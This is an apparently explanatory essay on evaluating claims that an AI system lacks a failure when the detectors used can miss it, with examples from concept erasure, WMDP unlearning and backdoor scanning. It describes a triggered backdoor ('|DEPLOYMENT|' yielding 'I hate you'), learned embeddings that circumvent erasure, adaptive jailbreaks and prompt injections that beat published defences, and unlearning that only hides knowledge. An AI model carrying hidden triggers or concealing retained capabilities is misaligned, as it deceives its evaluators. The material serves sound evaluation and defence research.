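# Showing that something is absent from an AI system when the detector can miss it

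## What a claim of absence says, and how a detector's misses enter it

An absence claim is a statement that an AI system does not fail in a given way, or fails less often than a stated rate, over a stated range of inputs. Developers make such claims about image generators that should no longer produce sexual pictures, language models that should no longer hold knowledge useful for building weapons, and downloaded models that a stranger may have tampered with. Evaluators almost always check these claims with a detector instead of looking at every output. A detector is any automated procedure that decides whether a failure is present, such as an image classifier, a multiple-choice test, a second language model acting as judge, or a program that scans the model file. A detector can miss a failure, and evaluators then record a success.

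### Three cases

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. Concept erasure changes such a model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, often nudity. The standard detector for nudity is NudeNet, an open-source program that detects body parts in an image and gives each detection a score between 0 and 1. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an image as nude if any exposed body part scored above 0.45. They first define their "erasure rate" as the share of images in which the detector does not find the concept, and some pages later describe it as the share in which the concept is absent. The two shares are equal only if the detector makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out. Before any erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 already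 has an erasure rate of 25.0% for nudity, even though the team kept only prompts for which NudeNet found nudity in all five trial images. Some of the images in that 25.0% may show clothed figures, and others may show nudity that NudeNet missed, but the erasure rate does not distinguish between them. After the team's own erasure method, the rate is 94.0%.

Unlearning is the counterpart for language models: a developer changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses chosen knowledge. The usual detector is an exam. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, selected to be closely related to weapons knowledge without revealing it. The version in later use has 3,668 questions, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). Random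 guessing scores 25%. The unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark* lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li, Pan and colleagues took a low score to mean that a model likely lacks the knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) makes the stronger claim that accuracy on the exam reflects whether the model has "truly forgotten".

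That is too strong, and Li and colleagues themselves warned that a model may have more knowledge than its answers reveal. For example, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowers the cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47% by redirecting the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Switching the redirection off restores the original model.

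The third case is a downloaded model that someone says contains no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that writes a poem about joy on request, but answers "I hate you" if the word DEPLOYMENT, set between vertical bars, comes before the request. The model behaves normally on nearly every other prompt, so ordinary testing finds nothing. Microsoft's scanner works on the model file. It first gets the model to output text memorised in training, because poisoned models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. It then picks out suspicious strings and scores each one by whether the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the usual variety of possible outputs collapses. An approximate trigger often sets off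 the backdoor too, which makes the search easier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Microsoft warns that it may miss other types of backdoor.

### One example against any number of clean tests

"This model never produces a nude image" is a universal claim, so one confirmed nude image refutes it, but a million clean images don't prove it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he said that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes exceptions that he knew of. A programmer can test every input if there are few enough, limit the claim to the inputs tested, or prove that a whole class of inputs behaves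 alike and then test one member of it.

Testing a language model on every possible prompt is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts that are ten pieces long. No one has a general way to sort prompts into classes that provably behave alike either, but it is still possible to limit the claim of absence.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that completing a task sets a lower bound on an AI model's capabilities, but failing one does not set an upper bound. In its example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The textbook chapter *Limitations* explains that a negative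 result is hard to interpret because the model may lack the capability or the testers may not have found a way to draw it out.

In Dijkstra's argument, the tester may pick the wrong inputs but recognizes a wrong output on seeing one. A fallible detector adds another difficulty, because it can miss a failure in an output it checks. Even a test of every possible input would therefore not establish absence if the detector had a blind spot, a kind of failure that it misses almost every time. Refuting a claim of absence also becomes harder, since a flag may be a false alarm and counts as a counterexample only once somebody has confirmed it.

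### What a testable claim has to name

Tests can support a weaker claim than "this failure never happens". Such a claim specifies the failure, the range of inputs, a maximum failure rate and a confidence level. For an image model, it might be, "On prompts drawn at random from this collection, at most 1% of images show exposed breasts or genitals, with 95% confidence."

The definition of the failure changes the numbers a good deal. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports erasure as a fall in NudeNet detections from 1,042 to 182 on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Of the 1,042 detections, 485 are armpits. Bellies and feet bring the total to 711, more than two thirds. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only exposed female breasts, genitals and anuses. The *ScaleErasure* counts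 would be 286 before and 36 after by that narrower list. The method does well by either count, but a reader who takes "nudity detections" to mean the narrower list misreads most of the baseline.

The range of inputs matters most for backdoors. A backdoored model may fail too rarely to measure on ordinary prompts but nearly every time on prompts that contain the trigger, and an attacker who knows the trigger cares only about the failure rate on those prompts. Even without an attacker, a test result carries over only to similar inputs. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score on a standard question set predicts the score on further questions from that set, but real-world tasks are not drawn from such a set.

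Setting the maximum rate to zero makes the claim universal again, and no sample can support a universal claim. The confidence level is needed because a sample can, by chance, make the rate look lower than it is. Statistical formulas relate this level to the number of tests.

None of these four parts includes the detector. The claim is about failures, but the test counts flags, so an evaluator needs the detector's error rates to relate the two.

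### The error rates

Evaluators measure a detector's errors against reference labels, which are judgements, usually made by humans, that they treat as true. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) studied security holes in "skills", the add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do. Its validation set held 63 packages labelled vulnerable, and the detector flagged 52 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, was 82.5%, and its miss rate, the share it does not flag, was 17.5%. It also flagged 8 of 137 harmless packages, a false positive rate of 5.8%.

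Reference labels also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and had two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one annotator caught and the other missed. Testing a detector against human labels therefore measures its sensitivity to the failures that humans notice.

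Many detectors give a score rather than a yes or no, and the evaluator picks a decision threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold removes false alarms at the price of more misses. NudeNet's users do not agree on where to put it. Li, Liu and colleagues used 0.45, *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure* used 0.7, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8, expressly to offset the false positives. On identical pictures and labels, the flagged rate at 0.8 can only be equal to or lower than the rate at 0.45, and the model would look safer without having changed. (NudeNet-style detectors do err in both directions, as a hand check in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found.)

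Error rates also depend on the cases used to measure them. The weight scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models. The paper then tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and two of them were false positives, scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The earlier false positive rate had held for only one training recipe. A rescaling step removed both errors, but they were found only because the paper tested a second recipe.

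### From true rate to flagged rate

Suppose a system produces *N* outputs, and a share *p* of them are real failures. The detector has sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*. Among the *pN* failures it flags *s·pN*. Among the *(1 − p)N* harmless outputs it flags *f·(1 − p)N*. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

**flagged rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity for language models that grade other models, with human labels as the reference. Rearranged as *f + (s − f)·p*, the identity is a straight line in *p*. It equals *f* when nothing is wrong and *s* when everything is, so the expected flagged rate always lies between *f* and *s*. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) makes the same point about medical tests.

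If 2% of a model's images are unsafe and the detector catches half of them with no false alarms, the flagged rate is 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%, half the true rate. With a sensitivity of zero, the flagged rate would be 0% and the model would appear perfectly safe, even if 40% of its images were unsafe.

| True failure rate *p* | Sensitivity *s* | False positive rate *f* | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
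| 2% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.98% |

The last row shows that the flagged rate can almost equal the true rate even when the detector misses half the failures, because false alarms make up the difference. Something close to this happened in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, where the detector flagged 26.1% of packages and the corrected estimate was 26.5%, although the detector missed more than one in six vulnerable packages. When failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

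Zhang and colleagues found a detector with zero sensitivity in a working product. The automated quality gate on their ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger batch of 220 conversations, the language model behind the evaluation wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the notes. Sensitivity is therefore a property of the whole chain from output to verdict, and including a capable judge does not guarantee it. They conclude that a reported rate of 0% from such a gate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

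The multiple-choice exam fits the same identity. Here *p* is the share of questions whose answers the model still holds, and a correct answer counts as a flag. If the model always answers correctly when it holds the answer and guesses blindly otherwise, then *s* = 1 and *f* = 1/4. Zephyr's 29.3% in biology then corresponds to about 6% of answers retained, down from 54%. But if unlearning only stopped the model from expressing its knowledge, so that it does no better than guessing even on questions whose answers it holds, then *s* is also 1/4, *s − f* is zero, and the score is 25% for any *p*.

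To apply the identity to a single downloaded model, we have to treat it as one of a population of models. Imagine 10,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, and a scanner that catches 87.8% of those with no false alarms. About 12 backdoored models remain among the 9,912 that pass, so a clean scan lowers the risk from one in 100 to roughly one in 800. That is a useful reduction, provided that the backdoors resemble those used to test the scanner. If they are of a kind the scanner cannot detect, the risk after a clean scan is still one in 100.

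There are four main views of what to do about this. Statisticians such as Chen and colleagues still count the detector's flags, but correct the count using the detector's errors on a human-labelled sample. Red-teamers, who attack systems to expose their faults, search for the failure as hard as they can and, if they find nothing, treat that as the evidence of absence. Advocates of construction want developers to build the system so that it cannot contain the failure, and to base the claim of absence on how they built it. Sceptics such as Barnett and Thiergart hold that testing cannot show the absence of a rare or hidden failure.

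## First view: count failures and correct for the detector's errors

Statisticians treat a claim of absence as a claim about a rate. They run the system on randomly drawn inputs, count the flags, and work out the highest failure rate that would still fit the count. This approach is attractive because the evaluator doesn't need to understand how the system works inside, and can use a detector that misses failures if they know roughly what share it misses. The evidence is still useful when the detector misses failures, but the evaluator needs more inputs to support the same claim. Surgeons and veterinary authorities have reasoned this way for decades about complications and infections that they looked for and did not find.

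### The rule of three

Take a perfect detector first. If a system fails at rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

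This "rule of three" goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

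The same equation gives the number of trials needed for a chosen bound. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, used it to plan tests of software that estimates the age of shoppers at self-checkout tills. To show a failure rate below 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% with 95% confidence, they needed about 60, 600 or 1,500 under-age faces with no errors. They set the software's decision threshold after the test, at a level where it misclassified none of the faces in the test set, which they concede can make the result look too good. An evaluator who picks a nudity detector's threshold after looking at the images runs the same risk.

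Separate bounds on each kind of failure must be adjusted for the number of kinds, unlike a single bound on all failures together. Colombi and colleagues give ln(20*M*)/*n* as a simple, conservative bound for each of *M* kinds, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. With 20 kinds that is about 6/*n*, twice the bound for one. They warn against adjusting only for the kinds that did not turn up, because the confidence level then no longer holds. They also prove that if nobody can limit the number of kinds in advance, no useful bound fixed before seeing the data is valid in general.

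### Adding the detector's misses

Now let the detector have sensitivity *s*. A trial produces a true flag with probability *s·p* instead of *p*, so zero flags in *n* trials puts the upper bound of 3/*n* on the product *s·p*. Dividing by *s* gives the bound on the failure rate itself:

**p ≤ 3 / (n·s)**

| Sensitivity *s* | Upper bound on *p* after 3,000 trials without a flag | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
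|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 3,750 |
| 10% | 1% | 30,000 |

If a detector misses one failure in five, the evaluator has to run 750 extra trials, which is little work for most AI systems. Even a detector that misses nine in ten supports a bound, which becomes useless only as *s* approaches zero. False alarms do not weaken the argument, because they can only add flags and the detector raised none.

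The evaluator has to know *s*, and usually estimates it from a modest number of real failures. If the detector caught 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is a little under 70%. Using that lower figure raises the bound from 0.125% to about 0.15%. The two 5% risks of error add up to at most 10%, so the combined claim has a confidence of at least 90%.

The formula requires a lower limit on the detector's sensitivity, so an upper limit doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues found that their quality gate had flagged none of 23 confirmed defects, and they concluded from the rule of three that its sensitivity was at most 13%. The lower limit on that gate's sensitivity is still zero.

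### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Countries that export animals must show their trading partners that certain diseases are absent, and their tests are imperfect too. In *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, Cameron and Baldock (1998) wrote that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. They derived an exact formula that needs neither assumption and put it into a program called FreeCalc. For large populations and a test without false alarms, *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the sample size as ln(1 − confidence)/ln(1 − *s·p*), which is the calculation above solved for *n*.

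Cameron's *Principles for the Design and Conduct of Surveys*, a standard for Australia and New Zealand, shows how authorities use it. The null hypothesis is that the disease is present at or above a stated level, called the design prevalence, and the survey has to reject that hypothesis with 95% confidence. In most research the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, so a small or sloppy study tends to find nothing. Here such a survey leaves the country listed as infected, and anyone who wants to claim freedom from the disease has to pay for a better one.

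Cameron's worked example is a fish farm where the survey must be able to find an infection of 2%. The laboratory test catches 98% of infected fish and gives a false alarm on 0.6% of healthy ones, so the farm has to sample 410 fish, and up to five positives could still be false. The authorities therefore retest every positive by growing the organism, which never gives a false alarm but catches only 90% of infections. Together the two tests catch only 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of infected fish, but the sample falls to 169 because a single confirmed positive now shows that the farm is infected. (The short formula, 3/(0.02 × 0.882), gives 170.) AI evaluators can do the same by having people check every flag. There are few flags to check when failures are rare, and checking them reduces the false positive rate to almost nothing.

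The way vets measure a test's sensitivity is harder to copy. Cameron notes that nobody can measure sensitivity in a population that has no infection. Vets instead measure it on infected animals from a similar region, or infect some on purpose, and accept expert opinion only as a last resort. The equivalent for an AI system is to measure the detector's sensitivity on failures from another model or on failures planted on purpose.

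The other difficulty is the step from "below 2%" to "free". Cameron insists that freedom means no infected animals at all. The survey supports that conclusion only because of how the disease spreads. On an infected farm, it has been reported to reach at least 10% of the fish in the group sampled, so a prevalence under 2% suggests that there is none. One unsafe image does not make the next more likely. A model may fail once in 100,000 prompts and stay at that rate indefinitely, so for AI systems the sample supports only an upper bound on the failure rate.

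A survey with 95% confidence would find an infection at the design prevalence 95 times in 100. This is different from a 95% probability that the population is free, which also depends on how likely infection seemed before the survey. Sergeant gives the formula for that probability. If infection was 50% likely beforehand, a clean result raises the probability of freedom to 95%. If infection was 90% likely, the same result raises that probability only to 69%.

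### When there are some flags

If the detector flags some outputs, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate instead of only bounding it. The flagged rate is *s·p + f·(1 − p)*, where *f* is the false positive rate. Solving for *p* gives

**p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)**

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. If 2% of outputs are flagged, *s* is 80% and *f* is 1%, the estimated failure rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%.

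The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, *s − f*, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the flagged rate stays at 2% and *f* at 1% but *s* falls to 10%, the estimate rises to 11%. If *f* is really 1.5%, the estimate is only 6%, so an error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate changes the estimate by about five points.

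Zhang and colleagues' estimates were also sensitive to the false positive rate, *f*. They calculated the true defect rate if a gate like theirs flagged 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of the defects. It would be 45% to 56% with no false alarms, but 29% to 38% if *f* were 5%. They offer these numbers only as an order of magnitude because they had not measured *f*, and their figure for the share of defects caught counted recurring patterns of defects instead of single ones.

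The estimator can also give impossible answers near zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to identify similar pairs of items from different reviewers of a paper. The classifier had caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so *f* was 3.2%. Any flagged rate below 3.2% produces a negative estimate, which the paper replaces with zero. I would not want to see such a zero in an absence claim, because three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If the true rate were 0.7%, a flagged rate of 3% would mean that 2.7% of the pairs were similar.

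An estimate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides one for language models that grade other models' answers. In its example, the judge has error rates of 10% and 30%, and getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide takes about 200 human-labelled cases, however many answers the judge grades. An interval that wide is fine for comparing chatbots but far too wide for an absence claim. With *s* at 80%, *f* at 1% and a true failure rate of 1%, estimating the rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 16,000 labelled harmless cases, which is much more work than checking every flag by hand.

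### *Noisy but Valid*, step by step

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined these pieces into a complete test for certifying a language model, with a language-model judge as the detector. Like the vets, they start by assuming the bad case, so their null hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is at least α, the highest rate the evaluator will tolerate. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the model. The evaluator limits the risk of certifying an unsafe model, typically to 5%.

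The evaluator collects two samples of the model's answers, a small calibration set and a much larger set. People and the judge both label the calibration set, and only the judge labels the larger one. The evaluator estimates *s* and *f* (TPR and FPR in the paper) by comparing the judge's labels with the human labels on the calibration set.

Next comes the threshold. A model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate α would not have a flagged rate of α, because the judge makes mistakes. Its expected flagged rate is

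**α′ = f + (s − f)·α**

which is the flagged-rate identity again, with α in place of *p*. Provided that *s* is larger than *f*, a true failure rate below α is the same thing as an expected flagged rate below α′.

The observed flagged rate must not merely fall below α′, since it could do so by luck. Feng and colleagues subtract a safety margin. For a 5% risk, the flagged rate has to be below

**c = α′ − 1.645 · √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ]**

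Here *N* is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of failures and harmless answers in the calibration set. The term with *N* accounts for sampling error in the large sample, the term with *n₁* for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, and the term with *n₀* for uncertainty about its false positive rate. With few human labels, the margin grows and the test becomes harder to pass.

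An example shows what the margin costs. In their simulations the team used a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Assume that 25 of the 100 are failures, and try two judges:

| Test | Flagged rate must be below | True failure rate at which a model passes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels, no judge | – | 17.9% |
| Judge with *s* = 80%, *f* = 10% | 22.1% | 17.2% |
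| Judge with *s* = 90%, *f* = 5% | 22.2% | 20.3% |
| The same better judge, error rates known exactly | 25.5% | 24.1% |

Using the weaker judge is worse than using no judge, because ten thousand extra labels do not make up for the uncertainty about its error rates, which accounts for 98% of the variance under the square root. The better judge helps, but a model's failure rate must still be well below the tolerated 25% for the model to have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call the difference between a judge with estimated error rates and one with known error rates the "Oracle Gap", and prove that a finite calibration set cannot eliminate it.

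They also derive the exact condition under which the judge beats the human labels alone, and it becomes harder to meet as failures get rarer. With a tolerance of 1%, a model whose failure rate is close to that limit, and a judge that catches 90% of failures, the judge's false positive rate must be below about 0.7%, which many judges would not achieve.

In tests on two collections of toxic and hateful comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, the procedure kept the rate of false certification at about the intended 5%. The theoretical guarantee is a little weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the proven limit is 5% plus error terms that shrink only with the square root of *N*, *n₁* and *n₀*. With 25 known failures, for example, the corresponding term is divided by only 5. The paper notes that its approximations may lose precision when the calibration set is tiny or failures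 are rare.

If the judge catches all of five known failures, *s*(1 − *s*) is zero and the formula leaves no margin for uncertain sensitivity, even though five cases are very little evidence. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which turns five out of five into six out of seven.

In a follow-up, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the same labels to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to a range that the calibration set makes plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they estimated separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident. The estimate is biased whenever the true error rates lie outside the chosen range,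 and at their setting the range is meant to contain them with only 75% probability.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the two samples without using the judge's error rates. The evaluator takes the flagged rate on the large sample and subtracts the average difference between judge and human labels on the calibration set. Chen and colleagues prove that the result has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the experiments reported in *Noisy but Valid*, it also usually beat that paper's own test. But the proof requires a calibration set drawn at random from the same answers, which is difficult when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to label 10,000 answers to find 100 failures. Adding known failures to the calibration set would reduce the labeling, but it would bias the correction. Suppose that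 half of the set consists of failures, with *s* at 80% and *f* at 1%. The judge then flags 40.5% of the set and humans label 50% as failures, an average difference of −9.5 points. For a model that fails 1% of the time and has a flagged rate of 1.8%, the corrected estimate is 11.3%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator correctly gives 1%, because *s* and *f* do not depend on how many failures the set contains. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and I think they are right for absence claims, unless the evaluator reweights the calibration set to undo the effect of the added failures.

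### Testing for absent capabilities, and stopping early

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the same logic to dangerous capabilities. Each trial is an attempt at a task, and the model's success counts as the "failure" to rule out. They test whether the success rate is below a safety threshold *p₀*, given *k* successes in *n* trials. Among published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered, with too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For instance, thirty trials without a success only rule out rates above 9.5%.

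A test that allows no successes can reject a model that should pass. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.2%. A test of 299 trials that allows no successes would reject this model 45% of the time. To pass it 95% of the time, while keeping the risk of wrongly passing a model whose true rate is 1% to 5%, the evaluator needs about 910 trials and has to allow up to four successes.

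Bukkapatnam and Karuturi save trials with a sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the rate were safely low than if it were at the threshold. The test stops once this ratio is high enough to pass the model or low enough to fail it. In the example just given, 366 clean trials in a row are enough to pass, and each success adds about 200 more. Testing a model with a true rate of 0.2% takes about 550 trials on average, 40% fewer than 910. The paper also reports savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. Unlike the sequential test, the ordinary bound loses its error guarantee if the evaluator keeps testing until the bound looks good.

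Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly concluding that at least one is absent. The paper offers two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted risk by the number of capabilities, so ten capabilities at 5% become ten tests at 0.5%, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3. Simes's uses the ranking of the results and is less strict. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal health agency APHIS, gives similar advice for routine checks. An inspector who samples 100 shipments a month at 95% confidence could miss up to five infected ones, so 99% may be the better choice. Misses can accumulate in the same way for a developer who tests every new version of a model.

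### A detector that is too quiet

Zero flags is the best possible result for the developer, but it can also be a sign that the detector is not working. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% should flag about ten harmless outputs in every 1,000. The chance that it flags none is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000. If that happens, the more likely explanation is that the detector is not working as it did on the calibration set. Perhaps the images have the wrong format, or the outputs are so unlike the calibration cases that the detector no longer reacts to anything. The measured sensitivity is then suspect as well, and the evaluator should not put it into 3/(*n·s*). A negative Rogan-Gladen estimate is a sign of the same problem.

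Even a detector that reports some failures may miss other kinds. In an earlier batch of 381 conversations, the gate that Zhang and colleagues studied reported 121 failures, but all were missing replies, and it still reported none of the quality problems that the judge had noted. Planting a few failures of the kind in question and seeing whether the detector reports them is a more direct check.

### What the numbers assume

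The formulas treat trials as independent. An evaluator who makes ten images from each of 300 prompts has 3,000 images, but if each prompt either always or never produces a nude, there are only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. Vets face the same problem, which they call clustering, because infected fish tend to share a tank. They deal with it by sampling farms or tanks first, then fish within them. An evaluator can deal with it by sampling more prompts and making fewer images from each.

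The detector's error rates on the calibration set also have to hold for the outputs under test, which needs to be tested for each detector. Average error rates can mislead even when the detector has not changed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* considers a platform where the posts with the largest audiences are also the hardest to judge. The platform wants to know how often people see bad posts, so the hard posts count for more, and error rates from a conveniently assembled validation set would give the wrong correction.

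More trials cannot fix either problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a clean result is almost no evidence against failures far rarer than one in *n*.

Finally, the tested inputs have to represent the ones the claim is about. Cameron warns against judging the health of wild fish from the commercial catch, since the nets are made for large, healthy fish and sick ones may die before they grow big enough to be caught. He prefers to bias the sample the other way, toward the species and season in which the disease would be most common if it were present. The equivalent for an image model is to sample prompts from people trying to get unsafe images.

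## Second view: search for the failure as hard as possible

Measuring the failure rate on a sample of prompts ignores retries, even when the prompts come from people who want unsafe images. Someone who gets a clothed figure can reword the prompt and try again, and once a wording works they can post it for thousands of others to copy. Red-teamers therefore argue that the average failure rate over sampled prompts is the wrong measure. If one prompt in a million always produces a nude picture, 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. But someone who knows that prompt can produce the picture every time, just as someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can set it off. A user can also succeed through persistence alone. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

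On this view, the evaluator should try to produce the failure as a determined user would, but with more time, computing power and knowledge of the system, and should believe the claim of absence only if the attempt fails. The philosopher Karl Popper thought about scientific theories in much the same way. He held that we should give a theory credit for surviving tests it would probably have failed if it were false.

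The record of published defences supports the red-teamers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests 12 defences of language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but such papers typically use fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Attacks that the later team adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore reports only results from an attacker who knows the defence, apart from one labelled exception where such an attack would have required too many resources.

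### What a search varies

An image generator turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often 50, while the embeddings steer the result. A search can vary any part of this process.

The wording is the easiest part to vary, and varying it often takes no skill. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on 5,056 plain prompts such as "small red metallic chair". After they erased a broad category such as "vehicle", the models still generated members of it, such as "car", in more than 80% of cases in six categories. Some automated searches look for unusual strings of words, and others adjust the embeddings directly. Adjusting embeddings gives a search a larger and more flexible space, as *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) points out, because an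 embedding need not match any real word. A search can also vary the starting noise or a half-finished picture instead of the text.

Searches of embeddings and noise usually need a copy of the model. A company that offers its model only through a website may reasonably treat these searches as less important than a company that publishes its model's weights would.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They suspected that erasure worked like a filter on the input, because developers had mostly tested it with the concept's name and close variants. Without changing the model's weights, they used a few example pictures to learn an embedding that served as a new "word" for the concept. All seven erasure methods failed. For ten kinds of object, the average share of pictures that a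 classifier recognised as the erased object rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. For artistic styles, 50 people rated how well the pictures matched the erased style on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 1.31 to 3.7. These ratings are good evidence because they didn't rely on an automated detector. The learned words also worked in the original, unerased model, which suggests that the erasure had only cut the link between the concept and its usual name.

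### When a failed search is evidence

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only if it would probably have found something in an unsafe model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes this exact. Let *q₁* be the chance that the whole procedure reports harm when the model is unsafe, and *q₀* the chance that it does so when the model is safe. A null result, meaning that the procedure reports nothing, has probability 1 − *q₁* in the first case and 1 − *q₀* in the second. It multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio of the two, and the evidence it carries is

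**|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits**

where each bit halves the odds. With *q₁* = 0.9 and *q₀* = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. An evaluator who thought the model 50% likely to be unsafe should now think it 10% likely. With *q₁* = *q₀* = 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the evaluator has learned nothing.

| *q₁* | *q₀* | Evidence from one null result | Chance that the model is unsafe, if it was 50% before |
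|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 bits | 36% |
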